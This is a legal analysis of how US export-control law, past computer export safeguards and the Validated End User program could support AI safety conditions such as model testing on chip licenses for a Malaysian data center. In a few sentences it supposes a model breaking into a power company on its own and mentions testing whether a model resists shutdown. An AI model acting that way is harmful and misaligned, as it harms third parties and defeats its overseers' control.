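Conditions on users have a long history too. Before December 2014, BIS often wrote licenses that barred nationals of embargoed countries from access to the items. It then dropped many such standard terms because the EAR already imposed the same limits. Remote use is harder to control because a customer who rents computing power over the internet never receives a chip. BIS instead controls the use of the chips in the data center. Under the January 2026 policy, the exporter must obtain the Chinese recipient's procedures for screening customers and give BIS a list of intended remote users with ties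 to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

The worldwide control on remote computing from November 2026 takes the same approach. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies once a data center gives companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H200s. If the Malaysian operator passed that limit after delivery, it would need a new license even though no chip had moved. The law firm calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", but that dispute concerns past conduct. The operator could hardly use it to escape a clear condition it had accepted to get new chips.

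ECRA also supports limits on what a chip computes. Congress told the Secretary to keep a list of threatening "end-uses" and to restrict transfers of controlled items for those uses, so it expected BIS to consider what happens after delivery. Under the January 2026 policy, exporters must confirm that the chips are not for nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons uses. The November exemption for commercial recommender systems likewise makes whether a license is needed depend on the kind of program a data center's customers run.

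Such limits are harder to check than location. Avellar and Grunewald rate two methods of verifying use that could be ready within about a year. They expect low effectiveness from comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, and medium effectiveness from auditing how much computing power a cloud provider gives each customer. BIS can require both as compliance measures under paragraph (7), because they check an existing limit on the chip.

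### Where the footing weakens

A testing duty is legally less secure because it governs something made with the chip. The Malaysian operator's model is not the item that BIS licensed, and since November 2026 model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, no longer have an export classification of their own. Unlike most conditions, such as a ban on missile work, a testing duty also requires the operator to act. It has to hire experts, run experiments and perhaps delay a product.

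The closest precedent is in the January 2026 policy. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud customers will transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes the transfer. The recipient and its customers also may not give military and other barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. BIS thus already claims some control over models based on the chips used to train them. But these terms limit who receives a model and do not require anyone to examine it. The independent laboratory tests that the policy requires cover only the chips, to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

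BIS could bring a test closer to the chip by writing it as a limit on use:

> The recipient shall not use the licensed chips to offer outside users a model trained on those chips until it has tested whether the model can help make biological weapons.

This version restricts how the chips may be used, and testing the model lifts the restriction. A court might still see it as a testing duty under another name, but BIS could point out that the operator remains free to leave the model untested if it doesn't offer it to outsiders on those chips. This leaves a loophole, because the operator could move the finished model to Chinese chips and offer it there without a test. BIS could try to close the loophole by banning the transfer of weights, but a ban would raise legal difficulties of its own.

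A requirement to report incidents raises a similar problem. A duty to report the theft of the chips concerns the licensed item. But if a model trained on those chips breaks into a power company while running on other hardware, the incident is connected to the licensed chips only through the model's training. BIS would have to explain how a report of the break-in helps it decide whether the operator should keep receiving or using controlled chips.

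### Chips bought elsewhere

The official might want the operator to test every model it trains, including models trained only on Chinese chips. This condition has the weakest legal basis of all, because training those models involves no controlled item. BIS would be using the operator's need for American chips to regulate the rest of its business.

BIS can still consider what the operator does elsewhere when it judges the operator's reliability. If the operator lets a foreign army use its Chinese chips to design missiles, BIS can reasonably doubt a promise to keep that army away from its H200s, and it can refuse the license. But to grant the license and require the operator to change how it uses the other chips, BIS would have to show that the change protects against misuse of the chips it is licensing.

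Mixed training runs are an easier case. An operator could easily evade a limit that counted only work on licensed H200s by splitting a run between them and Chinese chips. BIS could defend counting all the computing power in a run that uses any licensed chips, because the other chips matter only for measuring that run. It could not use the same argument to justify applying the limit to a run that uses no licensed chips.

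BIS has already threatened to restrict future exports in order to control how companies use chips they already have. Data centers that were already above the November 2026 rule's limit on remote computing must get a license within 90 days to continue, or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". But the older chips covered by the rule are controlled items, and BIS said this use of them posed a security danger, so the rule is poor support for a condition on chips that were never under US control.

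### Activities Congress did not list

A challenger would find further support in section 4812(a) of the U.S. Code. Congress gave the President control over transfers of items there. It also gave the President control over activities, but only when US persons carry them out in connection with nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services.

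AI development is not on the list. If an American engineer helps a Malaysian company build an ordinary chatbot, BIS can't require a license for the work itself. It could if the work supported a biological weapon, even if no controlled item was involved. Congress can lengthen the list, as it did in December 2022 when it added foreign "security" services.

The challenger would argue that Congress gave BIS no general power over AI development by Americans, so it cannot have meant BIS to supervise AI development by foreigners through license conditions. BIS has a good answer for conditions tied to the licensed chips. The activities list defines what BIS can control when nobody is asking for an item, whereas a license condition applies only to parties to a transaction that needs BIS's permission, and Congress expressly allowed conditions on foreign persons. This answer becomes much weaker if the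 operator's duties would continue after it returned every licensed chip, because BIS would then be regulating AI development itself.

### Model weights and informational materials

ECRA also contains a limit that applies regardless of connection. Under section 4813(b) of the U.S. Code, BIS may not use the statute to regulate the export, reexport or in-country transfer of items that section 203(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts. These include "informational materials" in any format, such as publications, films, photographs and artworks. The exemption does not cover some exports that the government controls on security or nonproliferation grounds.

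Chips are not informational materials, so the exemption does not prevent BIS from limiting where they go or what they compute. The exemption also has little to do with a test that the operator runs inside its own data center, because nobody exports or transfers anything. It could matter if BIS forbade the operator to publish a model's weights or send its outputs abroad.

A challenger would have a stronger case on outputs than on weights, because a model's essays and pictures look much like the materials Congress named. In 2020 two federal district courts blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because they found that the videos its users shared were probably informational materials. For weights, the operator could argue that a published file of numbers is information in digital form. BIS could reply that nobody reads weights like a book, and that a computer uses them to perform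 tasks, much like the software BIS has long controlled.

BIS never had to defend that position in court. Its unenforced AI Diffusion Rule covered only the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, which avoided the harder argument over published weights. Section 4813(b) limits all of BIS's ECRA powers, so BIS could not use a chip license condition to control exempt material that Congress has barred it from controlling directly. A safer condition would restrict the use of the licensed chips until the operator has tested the model, and would leave out publication.

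## What past computer and chip licenses have required of recipients

The Commerce Department has restricted the use of exported computers in this way before. Under rules it issued in 1996, it could bar the foreign buyer of a supercomputer from putting a program into regular use until security staff had certified that it served an approved purpose. It could also cap the buyer's monthly computing time, require an independent audit every quarter and demand reports of suspected violations. These rules are a fairly close precedent for limiting the Malaysian operator's training runs or having outsiders audit them.

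The precedent for requiring safety testing is weaker. Commerce designed the supercomputer safeguards to keep the machines from being used for weapons work, and its recent chip rules mostly screen users and protect American supply. None of its known published license terms requires recipients to test what their own software could do if it were misused or out of control.

### The supercomputers for India

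In 1987 India wanted a supercomputer from the American manufacturer Cray Research for monsoon research. For security reasons, the US government considered the two-processor model India had requested too advanced. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India settled for a one-processor model in a $20 million deal. The two governments signed one agreement on the sale and another with guidelines for future computer exports.

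The computer went to a weather forecasting center in New Delhi. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the United States sold it under strict conditions and kept it under direct US security until 1994. The conditions limited the machine's use in practice. In 1992 the Times of India reported that Indian scientists had tried to use it for "urgent calculations" on combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and that the center had turned them away. Stuart Auerbach retold the story in a 1993 article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

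Auerbach wrote mainly about a second sale, which failed. Cray had built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. For two years the US government could not decide how to ensure that nobody used it to design nuclear weapons or missiles, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then Indian scientists had built their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, ordinary computers. The latest Param was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy, and it sold for $350,000.

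A Cray representative told Auerbach that the company's product was better, but not by enough to outweigh India's anger at giving up control over how it used the machine. Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group opposed to nuclear proliferation, thought the outcome justified the policy because India at least had to develop its own computer.

India objected to the safeguards and walked away rather than sue. The Malaysian operator could do the same if it can get Chinese chips. Even a lawful condition can drive a buyer away, and BIS then loses the influence that the sale gave it.

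### The safeguards of 1996

In June 1991 the United States and Japan concluded talks on controlling supercomputers. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (1991) said the aim was to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. For sales to risky countries, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it called for "strict safeguards against misuse".

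*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), sorted countries into four tiers. Malaysia was in the second tier as a member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Buyers there needed an individual license only for computers above 10,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a level that a modern phone easily exceeds. In the third tier, which included India, China and the Middle East, every buyer needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS, and military or weapons-related buyers needed one at lower levels.

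After the departments reviewed an application, the bureau chose safeguards from a list of 36. The exporter then had to submit a safeguard plan that the recipient had signed and its government had certified. In the plan, the recipient agreed to carry out the chosen safeguards as a condition of the license. The list included the following duties.

| Subject | What the bureau could require |
|---|---|
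| Access | No use by nationals of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, and no connection to outside networks, without the bureau's permission |
| Records | Daily usage logs, kept for at least a year, and monthly reports on usage |
| Monitoring | Security staff at the site who could inspect any program, suspend a run in progress and examine its output |
| Computing time | No use beyond a monthly quantity of processor time without the bureau's written permission |
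| Audit | A quarterly audit by an independent consultant, whom both governments approved and the recipient paid |
| Violations | Immediate reports of suspected violations, from the recipient to the exporter and its own government, and from the exporter to the bureau |
| Inspection | A visit by US officials or the exporter at least once a year, on short notice, with access to programs and data |

Commerce could also require a two-stage check on software. Users wrote and tested programs in a development mode, where security staff could inspect their work. A program could use the computer's full resources only in production mode. Before it moved to that mode, the security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it conformed to the approved uses, and afterwards nobody could change it without approval. A university also had to form a review group, which set computing limits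 for each project and reported monthly on runs that exceeded them.

Buyers who used a computer only for ordinary business, such as banking, insurance or travel reservations, usually faced fewer conditions. AI safety conditions should also vary with the buyer's use, because ECRA allows controls only to the extent necessary. A license can require more of an operator that rents out chips for training frontier models than of a bank that uses them to detect fraud.

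The Export Administration Act had expired in August 1994, so the Bureau of Export Administration issued these rules under the President's emergency powers. No court appears to have decided whether the bureau could lawfully impose the safeguards. The lack of a ruling is only weak evidence that it could, because exporters had reason not to sue an agency whose approval they would soon need for their next sale.

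The safeguards required for supercomputer exports addressed the government's reasons for refusing a license. The Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* quotes a US official on the policy of the time, which was to deny an export to a country of proliferation concern if "you can't safeguard it", unless it was part of a government-to-government program. An interagency group had voted against a Cray computer for Israel because the site was off limits to inspectors. The government reversed that decision after it stopped treating machines below 7,000 MTOPS as supercomputers, since those machines no longer needed a security plan.

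### What remains of the safeguard plans

The regulations still contain some of these safeguards. The safeguards later moved to section 742.12 of the EAR and a supplement to part 742. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) removed the section on high performance computers but kept the safeguard plan as a requirement for license applications, placing it in supplement no. 2 to part 748, paragraph (c)(2). CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, still showed that paragraph in August 2026. The paragraph's stated aim is to ensure that the computers "are used for peaceful purposes". Exporters must also still file reports after they ship high performance computers to third-tier countries, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

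The later version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, is shorter and sets out a standard plan for buyers in the third tier. The plan has no monthly limit on processor time and no independent auditor, though the reviewing departments can add terms for riskier buyers. The buyer must keep two years of usage logs, remove programs that don't conform to the license, report security breaches to the exporter, and let US officials analyze any software on the machine. The buyer also needs permission for any upgrade or combination of equipment that would make the computer more powerful.

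When a license allows remote access, the form has a place for remote users to join the buyer's promise not to do weapons work. A drafter could use a similar provision to bind a data center's cloud customers.

Paragraph (c)(2) may not cover the Malaysian order. The requirement for a plan has generally depended on the destination and the computer's performance, and the standard plan was for countries that BIS considered riskier than Malaysia. BIS can still use the plan as a model and impose similar duties under its general power to attach conditions.

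BIS can also use the paragraph's survival to interpret that power. When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, it kept existing export regulations in force (50 U.S.C. 4826) and authorized "conditions" on foreign persons. The EAR already required foreign computer buyers to accept safeguards as a condition of their licenses, so BIS can argue that Congress used the word with that practice in mind. An opponent would answer that few members of Congress had read a supplement to part 748, and that the practice at most supports safeguards against weapons work.

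In 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* found that the government's compliance checks after delivery had reduced value because they established where a computer was but not how it was used. If an official cites the safeguards as a precedent, the other side will probably cite that finding.

### Licenses for data centers in the Gulf

Commerce has published much less about its recent licenses for the Gulf. In November 2025 it announced it had approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It said the approvals depended on rigorous security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee. The announcement did not specify those requirements, and ECRA generally lets Commerce keep licensing information confidential.

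A lawyer can cite the announcement to show that Commerce attaches reporting duties to licenses for large foreign data centers. The announcement does not specify what a recipient must report, which could be anything from serial numbers to security breaches. BIS's July 2026 notice on the UAE is more specific. It sets a deadline for two Emirati AI companies to become US companies or reapply, but this requirement concerns their nationality rather than how they train or test models. BIS has published more detailed duties for data centers in its Validated End User program.

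### The January 2026 rule for China

The most detailed recent terms are in the rule that made H200 exports to China possible. BIS reviews license applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter supplies nine certifications. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. The rule text in the Federal Register requires the following:

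| Subject | What the exporter must supply or certify |
|---|---|
| Sales and specifications | How many units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, and the chip's performance figures |
| American supply | No delay to US customers' orders for advanced chips, and no diversion of factory capacity that would otherwise serve them |
| Volume | Shipments to China and Macau of no more than 50 percent of the computing power shipped to US customers in the same product |
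| Barred uses and users | No military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and no remote access for barred parties |
| Customer screening | A description of the recipient's procedures for keeping barred users out |
| Remote users | A list of intended remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with an ultimate parent there |
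| Cloud services | Verification that the recipient and its customers will not send trained model weights to undisclosed users without permission, or give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips |
| Site security | A description of the recipient's physical security |
| Testing | A check of every shipment by an independent US laboratory before export |

BIS's explanation of the volume limit compares the quantities of a product shipped to each market, while the binding text compares the total TPP of those shipments. For a single chip model with fixed performance, both methods give the same limit. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, China and Macau together could receive up to 200,000.

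Under the 1996 safeguards, a supercomputer buyer signed a plan and took on duties itself. Under the January rule, the exporter makes the certifications, relying where necessary on what the recipient tells it, and an exporter that doesn't certify faces a presumption of denial. BIS could use the same design for safety by announcing that it will favor applications from exporters who certify that the recipient has agreed to test its most capable models for knowledge of pathogens. It could then make that testing a condition of the license, which would bind the recipient directly.

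The laboratory requirement is also a useful model for safety evaluations, at least in form. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, have the expertise to check the exporter's figures, and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a sample it chooses from each batch. BIS can withdraw its approval of a laboratory "at any time and for any reason". A drafter could apply most of these terms to companies that evaluate AI models. But an evaluator would examine something the recipient made with the licensed chip, rather than the chip itself, as the laboratory does.

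BIS said little about the legal basis for particular terms. It cited all of ECRA and all the Secretary's listed powers, including the residual clause, and said its purpose was to maintain American technological superiority. The rule therefore contains no argument that a lawyer could reuse to defend its limits on model weights.

### How close the precedents come

Limits on training runs have the best support. The 1996 monthly cap on processor time limited how much a recipient could compute, even for an approved purpose, and security staff could stop a run to examine it. The cap covered total use, but the limits that universities had to set for each project were closer to a cap on a single run. The main difference is that the earlier limits treated heavy use of a supercomputer as a possible sign of hidden weapons work, while a cap on training runs would rest on the theory that a large enough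 run is dangerous even if nobody is hiding anything. BIS would have to justify that theory separately.

Past licenses offer solid precedent for requiring recipients to report incidents that breach the license. A recipient in 1996 had to report suspected violations of its safeguards, and the later standard plan covered security breaches. Requiring the Malaysian operator to report any theft of its model weights would be an ordinary extension of those terms.

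It is less clear that they support a duty to report an accident in which a model breaks into a power company on its own. The drafter can strengthen the case for that duty by first forbidding the use of the licensed chips to run software that gains unauthorized access to other computers. If the model was running on those chips, the break-in would then be a suspected violation of the license, whether a person or the model intended it. The ban would still need a basis in the statute's purposes.

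The closest precedent for safety testing is the certification of programs before production use, which let Commerce make a recipient hold back its own software until someone had examined it. But the examiners only had to decide whether a program did what the license allowed. For a weather model, they could read the code and look at the output. A large language model has no single use to compare with the license, since the same model can answer questions about cooking and about pathogens. An examiner has to test the model's capabilities to find out whether it could be used for weapons work.

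BIS could therefore defend a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens as the modern form of an old check. An opponent would reply that in 1996 the government was worried about what the recipient and its users would do with the computer, while the test is about what strangers might later do with the model, perhaps on other hardware. BIS could reasonably answer that the purpose is still to prevent biological weapons and only the route to the weapon has changed. It could not use the old safeguards to defend a test of whether a model resists being shut down.

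### The payment on sales to China

The payments that President Trump demanded on chip sales to China show why the government's past use of a condition should not be taken as proof that it had the legal power to impose it. In August 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China if it paid the US government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December he announced a similar arrangement for the more powerful H200 at 25 percent.

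Section 4815(c) of ECRA provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed the 25 percent as an import tariff on certain advanced chips instead of putting it into the licenses. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.

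The tariff depends on the rule BIS issued the following day. That rule offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, and the chips must also undergo their laboratory test there. Nvidia's chips, which TSMC could otherwise ship straight from Taiwan to China, therefore have to enter the United States first, and the tariff is due on entry. The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500. Chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumers and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff may apply to few chips besides those headed abroad.

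Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, published in the online journal Lawfare, that the tariff is in effect an illegal license fee. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that the fee ban's words "in connection with" arguably cover a fee imposed under another statute. But the tariff might also reach some chips for domestic use, and it would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China, which weighs against treating it as a license fee. No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban.

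The government could add that Congress banned only fees for handling an application, while the tariff is due on the goods themselves. That is a fair reading of "submission, processing, or consideration". Dong still has the better argument on these facts, because Trump presented the payment as the price of the licenses and BIS's rule makes the tariff very hard to avoid.

Section 232 may not support the tariff either, because a president may use it only to adjust imports. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the section allows license fees on imports, and it confirmed in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that the section authorizes duties. But the Congressional Research Service points out that this tariff may be meant to raise money from exports, and that the government itself created the imports by requiring a test in the United States. It also cites press reports that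 the test is widely thought to exist so that the government can collect the 25 percent. If so, the laboratory requirement was meant to raise revenue and is a poor precedent for independent safety testing.

A charge of 25 percent of a chip's value may also conflict with the Constitution's Export Clause, which reads "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress can't authorize an exception. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to taxes on things closely tied to exporting, such as shipping documents and marine insurance, but not to general taxes that happen to fall on exporters. The Court also allows user fees that fairly match the cost of a government service, but the 25 percent charge has no evident link to what it costs BIS to review an application.

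Dong considers the Export Clause argument stronger for the H200 than for the H20. The H20 could go directly from Taiwan to China, and some cases suggest that the clause protects only goods leaving American soil. The administration sent the H200 through the United States to collect a tariff, which made it easier to argue that the chip is an article "exported from" a state.

Dong also argues that the payments are taxes, which only Congress can impose. As of March 2026, the only lawsuit the Congressional Research Service had described came from two Nvidia shareholders, who sought company records and did not ask the court to stop the payments. Chip companies have little reason to sue if winning could lead to the loss of their licenses. The same would be true of an AI safety condition, so a few years without a lawsuit would not show that it was lawful.

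A safety condition is easier to defend legally than the payment, because Congress expressly banned fees but has not banned tests or reports. The fee ban still affects how BIS should arrange testing. Evaluating an advanced model is expensive, and the official might want the Malaysian operator to reimburse a US government institute for doing it. If BIS required that payment as a condition of considering the application, it would probably violate section 4815(c).

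The 1996 safeguards required the recipient to pay a private consultant, and the January rule leaves testing to private laboratories that charge for their work. An opponent could argue that the ban on fees covers these payments too, because Congress did not specify who must charge the fee. The argument is weaker if the operator pays its own evaluator after BIS has issued the license, because there is no longer an application to submit, process or consider.

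## Using the Validated End User program for data centers

The 1996 safeguards and the January 2026 certifications both reached the foreign buyer through the seller's license application. A data center operator can instead seek approval in its own name as a validated end user (VEU), which replaces separate licenses for each shipment. This suits an AI safety condition because the company that would do the testing signs promises directly to BIS.

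The program's rules are in section 748.15 of the EAR and several supplements to part 748. BIS created the program in 2007, and until 2024 the program served only companies in China and India, most of them in the chip industry. On an archived web page, *Validated End-User Program*, BIS promised these companies that any exporter could ship them an approved item as soon as the order came in, and that they would no longer have to wonder whether a license would be granted.

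### Why BIS opened the program to data centers

BIS said in the Federal Register (2024) that it extended the program to get advanced chips to trusted operators faster in countries where exports of those chips require a license. It mentioned civilian benefits of AI such as remote patient monitoring, but also warned that models trained on these chips could spread dangerous abilities by "lowering the barrier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapons".

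This 2024 warning is more useful to a drafter than the similar list in the November 2026 rule, which concerned companies from Macau and arms-embargoed countries. It comes in a passage about adversaries' military capabilities, but BIS didn't limit it to models that adversaries train, and BIS promised safeguards against AI risks in the new program. An official who wants the Malaysian operator to test its models for knowledge of pathogens can therefore cite BIS's statement of the danger. The warning doesn't support conditions aimed at accidents or loss of control, which BIS did not mention.

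### How an operator gets approved

BIS rewrote section 748.15 in January 2025 and has probably now restored the October 2024 version, so the steps here follow that version.

Either the data center's operator or an exporter acting on its behalf can apply. The data center may be in any country for which advanced chips require a license, except those under a US arms embargo. Malaysia has qualified since November 2026, when BIS added it to the license requirement.

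The application must include the following:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless a legal prohibition or a similarly exceptional circumstance prevents it
- the operator's ties to governments, armed forces and companies on US restricted-party lists
- physical security, cybersecurity and staff access at each site
- how much computing power each intended use requires
- a plan for identifying, investigating and reporting incidents
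- a plan for keeping Chinese equipment and vendors out of the data center and its supply chain

The last item would require an operator that also uses Chinese chips to keep them out of the approved site. A single training run would then be less likely to mix licensed and Chinese chips, though the operator could still run Chinese chips elsewhere.

Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported when the program opened that the host government must also assure the United States that the technology will be "safe and secure". Malaysia's government would have to discuss this assurance with the Commerce and State Departments. BIS did not define "safe", but the rest of the rule suggests that it meant protection from theft and misuse. The two governments could still use these talks to reach an agreement that supports a testing condition, but only if the United States made commitments of its own, because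 a one-sided promise from Malaysia would give the United States no commitment to carry out.

The End-User Review Committee then decides. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense and Energy are members. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, the committee has 30 days to decide after its members receive a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. It must vote unanimously to approve an operator but needs only a majority to remove one.

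Because the committee's decisions must be unanimous, Defense can withhold its vote until the operator accepts a safety condition. If Commerce opposes the condition, Commerce has to appeal, whereas in ordinary licensing Defense has to appeal if Commerce rejects a condition it wants. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy hears the appeal and decides by majority vote, so Defense could still lose.

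If the committee agrees, BIS sends the operator a letter that lists the approved items and any conditions. BIS said in 2024 that it would tailor the conditions to the security and foreign policy risks of each case. Its examples, none of which involved testing a model, were security measures, bans on access for certain people, inspections, and limits on the computing power that an operator supplies to countries or companies of concern.

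The operator must also give BIS a signed statement agreeing to comply with all the program's requirements, accept the limits on use, keep records and let US officials inspect its site. The operator may use the items only at its own approved facilities, and never for activities restricted by part 744 of the EAR, such as work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters must obtain a certification from the operator before their first shipment.

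After that, the Malaysian operator reports to BIS every six months. Under the 2024 text, each report covers the operator's stock of controlled items, how it is using its computing power, who its customers are, and what they use that computing power for. BIS could use this information to check compliance with a safety condition.

The committee can revise, suspend or withdraw an approval, in whole or in part. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) used this power in September 2025, when it published a rule removing the Chinese plants of the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix from the program, effective 120 days later. An operator that stopped testing its models could lose its approval in the same way, and would then need licenses for further chips.

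### What the AI Diffusion Rule changed

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the data center program in two. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could become universal validated end users, which let them build data centers almost anywhere under one authorization. Companies from most other countries could become national validated end users, which needed a separate authorization for each country where they built.

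BIS set out the requirements for both in a new supplement no. 10. Operators could have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and they could not let their chips support human rights abuses. They also had to meet baseline security standards. Some of these standards did not take effect until January 15, 2026, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. By then BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule.

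A universal validated end user could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of a million H200s, it could have put up to 250,000 outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 in a single country such as Malaysia.

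Each national validated end user had a fixed ceiling in each country. It started at 633 million TPP in early 2025, or about 40,000 H200s, and was to reach about 5.1 billion TPP, or 320,000 H200s, in 2027. The Malaysian operator's order of 790 million TPP would have exceeded the ceiling in the first quarter of 2025 but not in the second.

The rule also barred BIS from imposing any requirement beyond supplement no. 10 as a condition of granting a universal authorization. BIS would have had to amend the supplement before it could make model testing a condition for an American cloud company. It could impose further requirements on national validated end users, depending on the risks of the location. The rule also dropped the duty to report how an operator and its customers were using the computing power.

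### Which text is in force

The eCFR still included supplement no. 10 in July 2026. In its November 2026 rule, BIS rescinded the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes" that the AI Diffusion Rule had made, and it listed part 748 among the parts being amended. The universal and national authorizations were such changes, so the October 2024 version of section 748.15 is probably the law again, without the shares by country, the ceilings or supplement no. 10.

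Some doubt remains about the current wording of section 748.15, because BIS did not undo all of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster says the November rule removed "most" of it but kept one of its license exceptions. Before citing any paragraph of section 748.15, a drafter should check the exact wording in the amendments to part 748 at the end of the November rule. In particular, they should check whether BIS is again free to add requirements for American companies and whether operators must again report how they use their computing power.

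### Whether BIS has approved a data center

BIS had apparently not listed any data center by May 2026, more than a year and a half after the program opened to them. It publishes its approvals in supplement no. 7, which listed no data centers in October 2024. The supplement's history shows only two amendments between then and May 2026. The first came from a December 2024 rule that included removals from the VEU program, published on the same day as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The second was the September 2025 rule on the Korean plants.

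BIS may have approved an operator without listing it yet. Under the AI Diffusion text, an operator could show exporters its approval letter until BIS updated the list. But there is no known Data Center VEU letter for a drafter to use as a model, and nobody knows how strictly the committee would apply its criteria.

### Two places to put a safety duty

An official could write the duty into the Malaysian operator's approval letter or amend the supplement that governs all applications.

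The letter is faster if an application is already under way, because the committee can agree on the duty during its review. It is also less public. The regulations list approved data centers by name and location, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note, but the list has no column for the conditions in the letter. Competitors and members of Congress might never learn that the operator had agreed to test its models.

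BIS has some precedent for terms written for a single company. Samsung's plant in Xi'an could receive almost any item under the EAR, but only if it was necessary for developing or producing NAND memory chips. That condition limited how Samsung used the items, whereas a duty to test a model goes further. If BIS put such a duty in one company's letter without a supporting rule, the operator could later argue that BIS had invented a requirement that the regulations don't mention.

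Amending the supplement avoids that problem. BIS would publish the duty, cite the ECRA provision that authorizes it and explain which danger it addresses, so applicants would know the terms before they applied. The amendment need not be slow, since ECRA lets BIS skip the usual proposal and comment period. The October 2024 rule took effect on the day BIS published it. Operators that BIS had already approved would need revised authorizations, which section 748.15 permits.

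A general rule has two disadvantages. BIS would have to justify it for everyone it covers, including operators that only host hospital records, and industry groups would have a published rule to challenge. BIS could reduce both problems by limiting the duty to data centers above a certain size that are used to train general-purpose models. The best arrangement is probably a short general rule that states the danger and the legal basis, with the details of the tests in each operator's letter.

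BIS could also start with a question instead of a duty. It could add this item to the information that applicants must supply:

> A description of how the applicant will determine, before anyone offers outside users a model trained in the data center, whether the model can help make chemical or biological weapons.

BIS can already ask the Malaysian operator this question, because the supplement on applications lets BIS request additional information. The committee also considers an applicant's ability to guard against misuse of its computing resources. The operator's answer becomes a continuing representation, so the operator must promptly report any material change. If the operator described a testing program and later abandoned it, it would have to tell BIS, and the committee could withdraw the approval.

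This is legally safer than an outright duty to test, because BIS would be judging whether the operator is trustworthy. It is also weaker, because an operator could answer that it has no plans to test anything, and BIS would then have to decide whether to refuse authorization for that reason.

A new restriction in part 744 would also bind validated end users, because they may not use their chips for any activity described there. The November 2026 control on remote computing is in part 744, so it applies to them without any change to their letters. But rules in part 744 generally also apply to companies outside the program, and BIS would need a much broader justification to require safety tests there.

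### Compared with a license or a license exception

A license exception is a standing permission in the EAR. Anyone who meets its terms can ship without applying to BIS.

| | Individual license | Data Center VEU | License exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes on the duty | The exporter and the parties named in the license | The operator, by its own signature | The exporter, and the recipient if the terms require a promise from it |
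| Who reviews the buyer first | BIS, usually with other departments | A committee of four departments | The exporter alone |
| What the public sees | Usually nothing | The operator's name, site and approved items | The terms, but usually not who uses them |
| Best use for AI safety | Conditions on one large order | Continuing duties for an operator that keeps buying chips | Simple facts that an exporter can check |

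License exceptions are a poor fit for safety testing because nobody at BIS examines the test before the chips ship. The exception that BIS kept in November covers advanced chips that private companies develop, produce or store. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* lists the exception's terms, which concern the recipient's location, ownership and planned use of the chips. An exporter can check location and ownership from company records, but it would find it harder to judge whether a Malaysian operator tested a model properly.

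Exceptions can also be too small to matter. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, which the White House equated with about 1,700 advanced chips. The Malaysian order is 29 times that limit.

An exemption could still help with American companies in Malaysia, which have no reason to seek a license or a VEU letter. BIS could require each company to certify, as a condition of its exemption from the license requirement, that it tests its models for the same dangers as its Malaysian competitor does. This requirement would need the same basis in ECRA's purposes as a license condition.

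The VEU program is the best of the three for an operator that expects to buy chips for years. BIS could set the testing duty once instead of renegotiating it with every seller, and could update it as models change. The duty shares a weakness with license conditions, because under section 748.15(h), conditions tied to particular items end if those items no longer need a license for that destination.

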